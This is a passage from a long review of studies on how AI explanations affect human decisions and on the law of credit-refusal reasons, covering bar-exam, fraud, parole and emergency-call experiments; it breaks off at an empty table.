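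- **Everything** (28 people) saw those statistics, histograms of the candidate's scores on each feature, and short profiles of three similar candidates.

All this information was correct, but the researchers had chosen it to mislead. They gave the accuracy figure without the 94.8% that would have put it in context. The histograms covered every feature in the data, which implied that the model used grades and test scores. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

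None of the groups saw feature attributions, which Correll and colleagues left out because importance scores would have revealed the rule. The study therefore tests how persuasive explanatory material is in general, and it isn't evidence against SHAP or LIME.

SHAP would have done well here. Suppose a tenth of candidates are Black, half are men, and the two are independent. For a Black man predicted to fail, marginal SHAP would give race a score of 0.675, gender 0.275 and every other feature exactly 0. This is about the easiest case for an attribution method, since the model uses two protected attributes directly and nothing else.

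### What people made of the bar-exam model

People in the Everything group agreed with the model on 82.6% of the candidates, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also followed 89.3% of the model's errors, compared with 75.3%.

The error figures are ambiguous because the paper calls them only percentages "of errors". They could be the share of the model's errors that people followed, or the share of people's own mistakes that came from following the model. If they describe the model's errors, the overall rates of agreement (73.9%) and accuracy (66.6%) imply that the model was wrong about only one of the eight candidates, so each person would have had only one chance to overrely on it.

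Average trust scores were 16.8 in the Baseline group, 20.1 in the Model group and 25.3 in the Everything group. Only the difference between the Baseline and Everything groups was statistically significant. People in the Everything group were also more satisfied with the explanation (34.2, compared with 26.4 in the other groups).

The similar candidates alone might explain part of the rise in agreement. Most candidates passed, so most of the similar ones had probably passed too. Someone who took this as evidence would predict more passes, and would then agree with the model about everyone except Black men, even without trusting it. Separate agreement rates for Black men and for other candidates would show whether this happened. This effect wouldn't explain the higher trust scores, though.

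On a scale from 1 to 7, people in the Baseline group rated the model's fairness across races 3.9, and both of the other groups rated it 4.8 (p = 0.035). Ratings of gender fairness, overall bias and overall ethics didn't differ significantly. One result at that level out of four questions is weak evidence, although the averages for the other three differed slightly in the same direction.

In their written answers, 12 of the 28 people in the Baseline group reported a problem with race or gender. Fewer people in the other groups did so, even though everyone saw the same predictions. Across the study, only three people partly identified what the model used, and nobody worked out the full rule. One participant called the model fair because "it has no racial or gender bias".

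People with less to read may have noticed more because they saw little besides the candidates and the predictions. That would fit the apartment-price experiments, in which seeing the model's weights made people worse at noticing a badly overpriced apartment.

### Eight versions of Shapley values

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether showing people feature attributions helps them make better decisions. They asked 37 participants to review cases with a tool that imitates the ones fraud analysts use, and collected 3,735 reviews. The cases came from five datasets, covering card fraud, two kinds of credit risk, income and health risks in pregnancy. The study didn't look at bias against any group.

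For each case, the tool showed the model's risk score and the applicant's or customer's data. It usually added a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values and short sentences generated from them, such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants answered "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

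The researchers compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in a feature treated as unknown. Software packages estimate Shapley values with different amounts of error, which could have distorted the comparison, so the researchers trained the same kind of neural network to produce all eight versions. Each participant saw a random mixture of versions and some cases with no explanation. The analysis adjusted for the dataset, the difficulty of the case and the participant's experience.

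The table gives the results as odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means the same odds as with no explanation. For clarity, it means the explanation was as clear as the average one.

| How unknown features are filled in | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| With average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| With random values from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
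| From the whole population (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| From the whole population, each feature separately (joint-marginal) | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| From people who share the known values (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| With values that would change the prediction (counterfactual) | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| From people with a certain range of model scores (filtered conditional) | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

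No version reliably made people more accurate, and none made reviews faster in a typical case. Filling in zeros made them about 16% slower. But the average-value, conditional and counterfactual versions raised confidence substantially. An odds ratio of 1.58 means that someone who would have felt strongly confident about half of the cases would instead feel that way about 61% of them.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that automation bias, where people trust an automated system more than it deserves, is a severe risk. The risk is real, but the study doesn't quite show the bias itself, because it reports how confident people were and whether they were right, not how often they followed the model. People also kept some sense of their limits, since they were less confident when the model was uncertain and when its score was far from the truth, with or without an explanation.

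The claim that explanations "consistently" increased confidence is also a little strong. All eight odds ratios are above 1, but several could easily be due to chance, including the one for the usual marginal version (1.11). The largest increase came from the conditional version, which is the one that can suggest that a feature is a proxy for race. An auditor might therefore want conditional values for finding proxies but have good reason not to show them to the staff who decide individual cases.

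The study could have missed a change in accuracy of up to about six percentage points in either direction for someone who is right about 80% of cases without help. The five professional fraud analysts among the 37 participants were no more accurate and no less confident than the others, but five is too few to show much about professionals.

Five of the seven researchers work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, which gave them access to real transactions and a realistic tool. This affiliation is also a reason to look closely at their advice about which versions to use. It is less of a reason to doubt the main finding, because a company that shows explanations to its customers' analysts would presumably have preferred to find that explanations improve decisions.

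### Faithfulness and sparsity didn't predict usefulness

Developers often choose between attribution methods by calculating scores that don't involve people. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues calculated several of these for each explanation. Two of them, the usual deletion test and an insertion test, measure faithfulness. The insertion test puts the deleted features back and measures how quickly the model's confidence recovers. Another measures sparsity, or how far an explanation concentrates credit on a few features. Many researchers assume that sparse explanations are easier to understand.

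None of the scores predicted greater clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations made people less confident. The version that filled in zeros did best on the deletion test, but people found it the most confusing. The filtered conditional version did best on the insertion test and was the sparsest, but people found it the second most confusing.

The design of the tool may explain the result for sparsity. The chart always had four bars, so people shown a sparse explanation still had just as many features to read, with one or two long bars beside some very short ones. That might look like weak evidence for calling a customer a fraudster. A tool that hid the short bars might produce a different result.

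An explanation can confuse people and still be faithful, but a developer who picks the version with the best scores has learned very little about how it will affect reviewers. Confidence isn't a good target either, since the versions that raised it most didn't improve decisions.

### Why explanations can look helpful when they only increase deference

Many early studies found that explanations made people more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* points out a flaw in this evidence. In eight studies it examined, the model alone was more accurate than the people using it, so they could have improved just by following it more.

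In Lai and Tan's work on fake reviews, unaided people were right only 51% of the time, compared with the model's 87%. If they took the model's answer for a random 60% of the reviews and used their own judgment for the rest, they would be right about 73% of the time. Taking its answer for 70% of the reviews would raise this to 76%, even though they hadn't spotted any of its mistakes. An explanation that made people more trusting would therefore appear to have improved their judgment.

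The researchers ran experiments with 1,626 people on tasks where the model and unaided people were about equally accurate. On beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's prediction and its confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. Adding LIME highlights gave 88%. People and the model could clearly correct some of each other's mistakes, but the highlights didn't help them do it. Highlights that a person had chosen didn't significantly improve accuracy either, so LIME can't be the only problem.

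To reduce overreliance, they also tried highlighting evidence for both answers when the model was relatively unsure. People agreed with the model less in these cases, but they weren't significantly more accurate. As with the gendered words in the biographies, the highlights gave people a reason to doubt the model without showing them which answer was right.

### Placebo explanations

If explanations persuade people partly just by being present, an explanation with no content should also persuade them. The classic evidence is a photocopier experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked people in a library to let her go first. When she had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said it was "because I have to make copies", which is not a reason to go first.

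Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested explanations in a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones and ten saw placebos, such as a request for personal details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

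Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad. Four of the ten people given real explanations chose it, as did four of the ten given placebo explanations. Trust ratings were also similar in these two groups and mostly higher than in the group without explanations.

With ten people in each group, Eiband and colleagues sensibly described the results without testing their significance. The placebo explanation for the salad also contained some information. It told people that the recommended meal would give them the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. That is a poor reason to believe the claim, but the claim could still matter to someone whose mother wants to lose weight. Three people in the placebo group chose something else but said they knew that, according to the algorithm, the salad would give a better result.

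Placebo explanations don't always make people more likely to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people guess whether songs were winners or losers at the Eurovision Song Contest, with help from an AI. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. The bogus explanations may simply have reminded people to use their own opinions of the songs, and people usually have less knowledge to draw on when predicting whether a stranger will pass the bar exam.

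Explanations can also draw attention away from what users need to check. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants used AI advice to plan nurses' shifts while eye trackers recorded where they looked. When the advice came with an explanation, they looked at the explanation and gave a smaller share of their attention to the shift plan. They didn't accept significantly more advice or feel significantly more confident, so it isn't clear whether the shift in attention did any harm. It would matter most when the advice was wrong and the only sign of the error was in the plan.

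### Reasons written by a language model

Language models now write many explanations in fluent prose, which could make the explanations more useful or just more persuasive. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested this with 320 people. Half predicted whether a person in the 1994 census data had a high income, and half predicted whether a student would pass a course. The AI predictions came from GPT-4o and were right about 70% of the time.

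Some people saw only GPT-4o's prediction. The others also saw its reasons, which the researchers had asked it to write in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. These reasons were text that GPT-4o wrote along with its answer, not feature attributions, and they didn't necessarily describe how it had reached that answer.

The reasons didn't significantly change accuracy (p = 0.44), but people followed the AI significantly more often with neutral reasons than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). Mild persuasion had a similar but weaker effect. Extreme persuasion was less effective, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. It also made them take longer to decide.

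In an exploratory analysis, the increase in agreement came largely from cases where the AI was wrong, which may explain why agreeing more often with a fairly accurate AI didn't help. An AI that is right 70% of the time gives more than twice as many correct answers as wrong ones, so following both kinds slightly more often should raise accuracy. For accuracy to stay exactly the same, the rate at which people followed wrong answers would have to rise more than twice as much as the rate at which they followed right ones. The data aren't precise enough to show that it did, but they are consistent with the reasons making it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones.

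GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one would make fewer mistakes. Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and didn't expect the pattern to change much, but they haven't repeated the experiment with people.

A study of a different task offers some support. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues found that people screened proposals better with AI recommendations than without them. Adding written reasons made people more likely to follow the recommendations but didn't improve their screening. The reasons may also have led people to reject more of the promising but unconventional proposals, which is worrying if the same happens to unusual candidates for a job or a loan.

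### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) pose the most serious challenge to all of this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that overreliance on AI is avoidable because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In their view, most explanations fail because they don't make checking easier.

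A simple version of the idea goes like this. Suppose an AI is wrong with probability e, a wrong answer costs you L, and checking takes effort worth c. If checking always leads you to the right answer, it is worthwhile when:

c < e × L

If the AI is wrong one time in five and a right answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If a right answer earns one cent, checking is worth only a fifth of a cent of effort, so it is sensible to accept the AI's answer. An explanation helps if it reduces the effort of checking enough to change that decision.

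To test this, the researchers asked 731 people across five studies to find the way out of mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and an AI recommended the right one 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the recommended exit, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path didn't reduce overreliance in small and medium mazes, but it did in the largest, which had 50 squares on each side. Solving a maze of that size is hard, while checking whether a highlighted line crosses a wall is much easier. Written directions ("left, up, right") are tedious to follow, and people who saw them overrelied about as much as people who saw no explanation.

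The researchers then made the errors more obvious by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version. In another study, people overrelied less when a right answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. A final study found that people valued explanations more when the maze was hard or the explanation was easy to read.

This is good evidence that overreliance depends on effort and rewards, and it explains many of the disappointing results elsewhere. To check a written argument about a reading-comprehension question, for example, people have to read the passage, which is most of the work of answering the question. The histograms in the bar-exam study gave people more to read without making any prediction easier to check.

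But explanations are unusually easy to check in mazes, because a highlighted path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall effectively proves that the answer is right. A feature attribution doesn't prove anything about the case. A fraud reviewer who learns that the size of a payment and the time of day raised its risk score knows why the model flagged it, but still has to investigate whether the payment was fraudulent, so the explanation hasn't reduced c. Similarly, the clinicians who saw highlighted bones could easily tell that something was odd, but they still had to diagnose the patient.

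Vasconcelos and colleagues might reply that this is a reason to design better explanations. That seems possible for some decisions. A fraud tool could link each reason to the transactions behind it, so that a reviewer could confirm in seconds that a card had been used in two countries within an hour. An equivalent is much harder to imagine for predictions such as whether someone will repay a loan or pass an exam, because nothing on the screen can show whether the prediction is correct.

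Attributions can sometimes make it easy to check whether a model's reasons are legitimate. In the bar-exam study, people had to infer the model's rule from eight predictions, and nobody managed it. A chart with bars only for race and gender would have shown them at a glance which features the model used.

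## Refused credit and the legal right to reasons

Unlike the doctors and recruiters in the earlier cases, someone who is refused a loan can't override the model. But in the United States and the European Union, the law may entitle them to an explanation. The explanation helps them find mistakes in their own file, but it does much less to expose discrimination because it doesn't show how the lender treats other applicants.

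### The American duty to state principal reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids American lenders from discriminating on grounds including race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. It also entitles people to specific written reasons when a lender turns them down, closes their account or refuses to raise their credit limit.

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. The lender can't just write that the applicant missed the qualifying score. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, even if the applicant can't see how a factor, such as the age of their car, relates to credit. But the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant".

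The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, explained how these rules apply to machine learning in its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). Lenders must not use a model that is too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons, and not understanding their own model is no defence. A footnote adds that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders who use them must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may not be possible for less interpretable models.

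The CFPB withdrew that circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (CFPB, 2025) describes the withdrawals as "not necessarily final". The duty to give reasons still applies because it comes from the act and the regulation. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reported that the agency had issued a new circular restating the duty, but this is unconfirmed.

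### Turning attributions into reason codes

Refusal notices usually contain reason codes, which are short standard phrases such as "length of credit history". A lender with a complicated model can produce them from feature attributions:

1. Calculate how much each feature raised or lowered the applicant's score, compared with some reference.
2. Add together the attributions of features that describe the same thing, such as several columns about card balances.
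3. Rank the results that lowered the score.
4. Print the standard phrase for the top few.

The choice of reference can change the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit. Suppose a model adds 4 points for each year of credit history, subtracts 2 for each percentage point of income spent on debt, and subtracts 10 for each missed payment. An applicant has three years of history, spends 45% of their income on debt and has missed one payment. The last two columns show how many points the applicant loses on each feature.

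| Feature | Applicant | Average applicant | Average approved applicant | Points, compared with all applicants | Points, compared with approved applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 3 years | 8 years | 14 years | −20 | −44 |
| Income spent on debt | 45% | 30% | 27% | −30 | −36 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

The main reason for the refusal is debt if the applicant is compared with all applicants, but a short credit history if they are compared with approved applicants. The missed payment counts only in the second comparison. Both lists of reasons describe the model correctly, but someone who received the first might start paying off debt, while someone who received the second might wait until their credit history is longer.

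The rule that reasons must be factors the lender actually scored also favours marginal SHAP over conditional SHAP. In the neighbourhood example, conditional SHAP could put race on the notice, which would be inaccurate because the model doesn't use race. A lender who follows the rule carefully will therefore use marginal SHAP, which doesn't show that neighbourhood is acting as a proxy for race.

### The same letter from two lenders

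Suppose a lender refuses everyone with less than five years of credit history and approves everyone else. Of 1,000 applicants under 30, 600 have a history that short, compared with 100 of 1,000 older applicants, so the lender approves 40% of the younger group and 90% of the older one. It sends out 700 refusal notices that accurately cite length of credit history as the reason.

A second lender uses the same rule, but 350 of its applicants in each group have short credit histories. It approves 65% of both groups and also sends 700 notices citing length of credit history. A 24-year-old who receives one can't tell which kind of lender sent it. Even someone with all 700 notices would still need to know the applicants' ages and how many people in each group the lender approved.

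The 2022 circular cites court rulings that the duty to explain discourages discrimination, because lenders know they will have to give their reasons. That makes sense when a lender would have to write "sex" on the notice, but the duty deters discrimination much less when the true reason is a proxy that looks legitimate.

As with the income model, the gap doesn't prove that the first lender did anything wrong, but the notices don't even show that there is a gap to investigate.

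### Dun & Bradstreet and the European right to an explanation

European law gives people a somewhat different right, which the Court of Justice set out in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract. A mobile operator in Austria refused the contract to a customer, known as CK, because the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company argued that trade secrecy exempted it from telling her anything more.

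An Austrian court disagreed in 2019, but the company gave her no further information. It had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that indicated very good credit, even though the operator had refused her for bad credit. An expert appointed by a Vienna court proposed giving her the data used about her (such as date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the explanation.

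In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as giving people "a genuine right to an explanation" of automated decisions. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, however complex, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A printout of 200 SHAP scores would probably fail that standard too.

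The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This could be more useful than an American reason code, since an applicant who is told that "five years of credit history would have been enough" knows what to aim for. But both of the lenders above would give the same explanation.

If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This rule covers the list of other people's scores. Of everything the expert proposed, this list could most easily reveal a difference between groups if combined with information about the people on it, but CK was also least likely to receive it.

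The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. An earlier judgment made it harder for lenders to avoid the right by having an employee sign off on each refusal. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a related right for people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. They are entitled to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

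### Testing for disparate impact

Finding the first lender's gap requires comparing its approval rates for younger and older applicants. American lawyers call the discriminatory effect of a neutral policy disparate impact, whereas disparate treatment is when a lender bases decisions on a protected attribute or a proxy for one. Disparate impact can be lawful if the policy has a legitimate business justification. Testing for it requires data about all applicants.

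In 2026 the federal government removed an important legal reason for lenders to run such tests. Regulation B had referred to an "effects test" since 1977. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes the rule that eliminated it on 21 July. The CFPB now holds that ECOA doesn't cover disparate impact. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A lender that relies on a proxy by accident is unlikely to leave such evidence.

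The rule may not last. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's interpretation. Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two civil-rights and community-development groups sued on 29 October to overturn the changes. The rule interprets only ECOA, so it doesn't settle what other laws require. It also doesn't forbid lenders to compare outcomes across groups.

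In November 2026, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

### A lender's test for proxies

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* proposes a way to measure how strongly a single feature reveals someone's group. Its author, Nirek Sharma, works for Upstart, an AI lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

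The test divides a feature's values into ranges and finds the share of people in each range who belong to a protected group. If the highest share reaches a threshold T, the feature counts as a proxy. The threshold depends on the group's share of all applicants, π, and on a strength of evidence, B, that the lender chooses:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

B is how many times more common a range of values must be among members of the group than among everyone else. With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half of applicants and about 83% for one that makes up a fifth. A fixed threshold of 95% would make it much harder to detect proxies for small groups, because a range would have to be about 614 times more common among members of a group that makes up 3% of applicants.

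Looking for the most revealing range also finds proxies that averages miss. In the 1994 census data, a standard measure of association linked birth in the United States more strongly to the Asian and Pacific Islander category than birth in China, India or Vietnam. Sharma's test flagged those three countries as proxies.

Whether a feature passes the test depends on the choice of B. For the first lender above, a credit history of less than five years is six times as common among younger applicants (60%, compared with 10%). The feature would pass at B = 19, which Sharma uses for simulated data, and fail at B = 3, which he uses for a real dataset. The lender's approval rates are 40% and 90% with either value of B.

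Lenders often delete features that they identify as proxies, which can make predictions worse. Sharma instead trains a second model to adjust the feature so that it reveals less about the group. In Californian census data, the lowest levels of education were a proxy for one racial category. Deleting education lowered the income model's AUROC from 0.896 to 0.887. Three adjusted versions all revealed less about race and preserved between 51% and 89% of what education had added. In lending, such an adjustment would complicate the refusal notice. It depends on the applicant's other features, so a reason such as "length of credit history" would no longer accurately describe what the model had scored.

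Sharma acknowledges several limits to the test. It examines one feature at a time, but features that pass individually can together reveal someone's group, so he also recommends checking for disparate impact. It isn't settled whether the law allows lenders to use demographic data this way, even only during development. Lenders often have to estimate race from names and addresses, which makes the test unreliable for features such as zip codes.

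### Correcting errors and deciding whether to appeal

The best argument for individual explanations is that they let people correct wrong data. Someone who has never missed a payment will know that a notice citing one is wrong. This is much easier than looking for a proxy, because applicants can compare the reason with what they know about their own lives. If information in a consumer report contributed to the refusal, American lenders must also name the company that supplied it, as PYMNTS notes, so the applicant knows whom to ask for a correction.

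A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 goes further. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny them a loan or account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. CK's case also shows the value of a right to reasons, because without it she would have been much less likely to discover that the score she was sent contradicted the one used to refuse her.

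But explanations may also make people less willing to challenge a decision. Researchers in Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some received a general explanation of how the AI worked, some received a specific explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received none. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, the average intention to appeal on a seven-point scale was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with the general one and 4.33 with the specific one. Explanations also raised confidence in the reliability of the process from 2.82 to 4.22.

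The researchers present this as good news for the legitimacy of courts, and it might be if the people who gave up had weak cases. The reported results don't separate justified appeals from hopeless ones, so explanations may discourage both, much as they can reduce both corrective and detrimental overrides. The general explanation worked almost as well as the specific one, which is slightly worrying because knowing how a system works in general is little help in judging whether it was right in your case. The strongest link between explanations and trust was a feeling of being treated with respect, which people can have even when the decision is wrong.

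Participants were saying what they would do about an imaginary ruling, and people with money or freedom at stake might behave differently. A more informative experiment would give explanations to people whose files contained known errors and count how many noticed the errors and appealed.

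## Parole and emergency decisions with the bias displayed or the advice removed

Software could show the staff who make lending decisions how the lender treats other people, which a refusal letter can't show an applicant. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, put a chart of a model's ethnic bias beside its parole recommendations. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, removed the recommendation and left only a warning about risk. Both teams report fairer decisions, but the evidence for the chart is much weaker than it looks.

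### A chart of ethnic bias beside each recommendation

The 48 participants in the parole study were American non-experts, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They read profiles of prisoners and decided whether to grant each one parole. In some cases, they also saw an AI recommendation to grant or deny it.

The chart accompanied some of these recommendations. A dashed red line marked the size and direction of the model's overall bias, and horizontal bars showed how much each feature contributed to it. Pointing at a bar brought up a note about that feature's effect on people. The overall bias was a gap in positive predictive value (PPV), which here means the share of people denied parole who would in fact have reoffended:

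S = PPV(majority) − PPV(minority)

contribution of feature j = S − average S after shuffling feature j among the candidates

Suppose 70% of the white prisoners whom a model would keep in prison would have reoffended, compared with 50% of the Black ones. This gap of 20 percentage points means that a larger share of the model's denials are mistakes when the prisoner is Black. If shuffling the number of prior crimes shrinks the gap to five points, that feature contributed 15 points.

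The profiles came from the COMPAS records for Broward County. The researchers removed the link between race and reoffending, so nothing in the profiles would justify treating Black and white candidates differently. They sampled equal numbers of people who had and hadn't reoffended from each combination of race and sex, then copied each criminal history, with its outcome, to the other three combinations. They added names, ages and photographs drawn at random from the matching group.

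The study used a within-subjects design, so each person worked under all three conditions, in an order that varied between people. They made eight decisions alone, 16 with recommendations, and 32 with recommendations and charts. The researchers doubled the number each time so that every combination of race, sex and outcome appeared with both recommendations, and then with charts of both high and low bias. The recommendations were therefore right exactly half the time for every group.

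| | Alone | With recommendations | With recommendations and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Racial gap in accuracy | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Racial gap in parole denials | 27.1 points | 18.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Gap between the sexes in accuracy | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 58.9% | 56.6% |

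Accuracy barely changed, but all three gaps in the table fell significantly across the conditions. Most of the other gaps the researchers measured did too, though not the gap in PPV, the measure the chart displayed. The paper's abstract says the charts improved fairness only "marginally" compared with recommendations alone. The conclusion calls this improvement significant, but the paper reports no direct test of it for any of the gaps.

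The small fall in agreement with the AI could easily be due to chance (p = 0.305). Someone who ignored the recommendations would have agreed with about half of them, so people still gave some weight to advice that was no better than guessing.

### Gaps that shrink when people make more decisions

The researchers calculated each person's gap separately and ignored its direction, so that one person's bias against Black candidates wouldn't cancel out another's bias against white ones. But a person with no bias can still have a gap by chance. With only four candidates of each race, someone might get three of the Black candidates right and two of the white ones, a gap of 25 points.

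Such accidents average out over more decisions. For someone who is right 60% of the time regardless of race, the expected gap in accuracy is about 27 points over eight decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The reported racial gaps were 26.6, 16.7 and 11.1, so most of the apparent improvement could come from asking more questions. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that chance inflates common summaries of group differences, especially when some groups are small.

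Daish and colleagues say that they ran a simulation before the study and found that the different numbers of questions had no significant effect, but they give no details, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. The gap between the sexes also fell by about as much as the racial gap, although the charts described only ethnic bias and the researchers never told participants that the AI might discriminate by sex. One would expect this if the number of decisions caused both gaps to shrink.

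The researchers also report that people's own PPV rose from 45.3% alone to 62.8% with the charts, and conclude that the charts helped people deny parole to the right candidates. But half of the candidates had reoffended, so people who were right 60% of the time should have been right about more than half of their denials, even without help. The 45.3% figure may include zeros for people who denied nobody, which would happen more often with eight decisions than with 32.

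A fairer comparison would use the same number of decisions in each condition. The data already allow this, because each person saw 16 charts showing high bias and 16 showing low bias. If people followed the recommendations less often when the chart showed high bias, the chart's content changed their behaviour. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

### Random charts and real errors

Even if the charts made people fairer, they didn't help anyone correct a biased model, because the researchers had no access to the COMPAS model and used random numbers for the charts instead. A chart showing high bias was as likely to accompany a good recommendation as a bad one, and the recommendations treated both races equally. At most, the study could show that seeing such a chart makes people more careful about race.

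The charts were also fairly hard to use. After watching a video about them, people correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. Their average rating of the tool's usability fell from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100 when the charts were added.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings about an AI that made systematic errors unrelated to race or gender. People sorted images of tissue by whether most of the cells were dark or light, and the AI gave the wrong answer for one particular mixture. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced people's errors on those images from about 30% to 17%. In the third, the same warning hardly helped while the AI was on. People misclassified 32% of those images with the warning and 35% without it, compared with 4% for people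 who had no AI. The right answer was easy to see in this task, so a warning might well do less for parole decisions.

Mistaken warnings can also do harm. Vicente and Matute cite *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023), in which people trusted a fair model less when it came with an explicit warning about bias.

A chart can show a real model's bias. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) adapted Shapley values to divide up the gap between two groups instead of a single prediction. The scores add up to the difference in the model's average output for the two groups. In the neighbourhood example, neighbourhood would get the whole gap of 0.8 and race would get 0. This is more useful than an ordinary SHAP list because it shows the gap and which feature produces it.

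A gap is also harder to hide with such scores. Begley and colleagues retrained an income model so that its output no longer depended on sex. The score for sex fell to zero, but the scores for marital status and relationship rose. The total gap between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, and the old and new models agreed on more than 98% of people.

*Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) points out that features favouring opposite groups can cancel out, so a chart could show long individual bars for a model with no overall gap.

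### Police or medical help

Adam and colleagues studied emergency decisions with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each person read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, all about men having a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described the man as African-American or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* (Nadis, 2022) quotes one summary saying that a delirious man hadn't taken drugs or alcohol "as he is a practicing Muslim". Because the same summary appeared with different identities, a difference in how often people called the police is good evidence of bias.

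One group had no AI. The other four got advice from GPT-2, an early language model, which the researchers had trained further on 2,000 short sentences. One version recommended the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men, and the other treated the groups equally. The researchers also presented the advice in two ways:

- **Recommendation:** the screen said that the model thought the participant should call for police help, or for medical help.
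- **Flag:** the screen said that the model had flagged the call for risk of violence, or showed nothing.

A flag appeared in exactly the cases where the model would have recommended the police. According to Nadis, participants didn't know that the model might be biased.

The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and bold figures are statistically significant.

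| | No AI | Recommendation, unbiased | Recommendation, biased | Flag, unbiased | Flag, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
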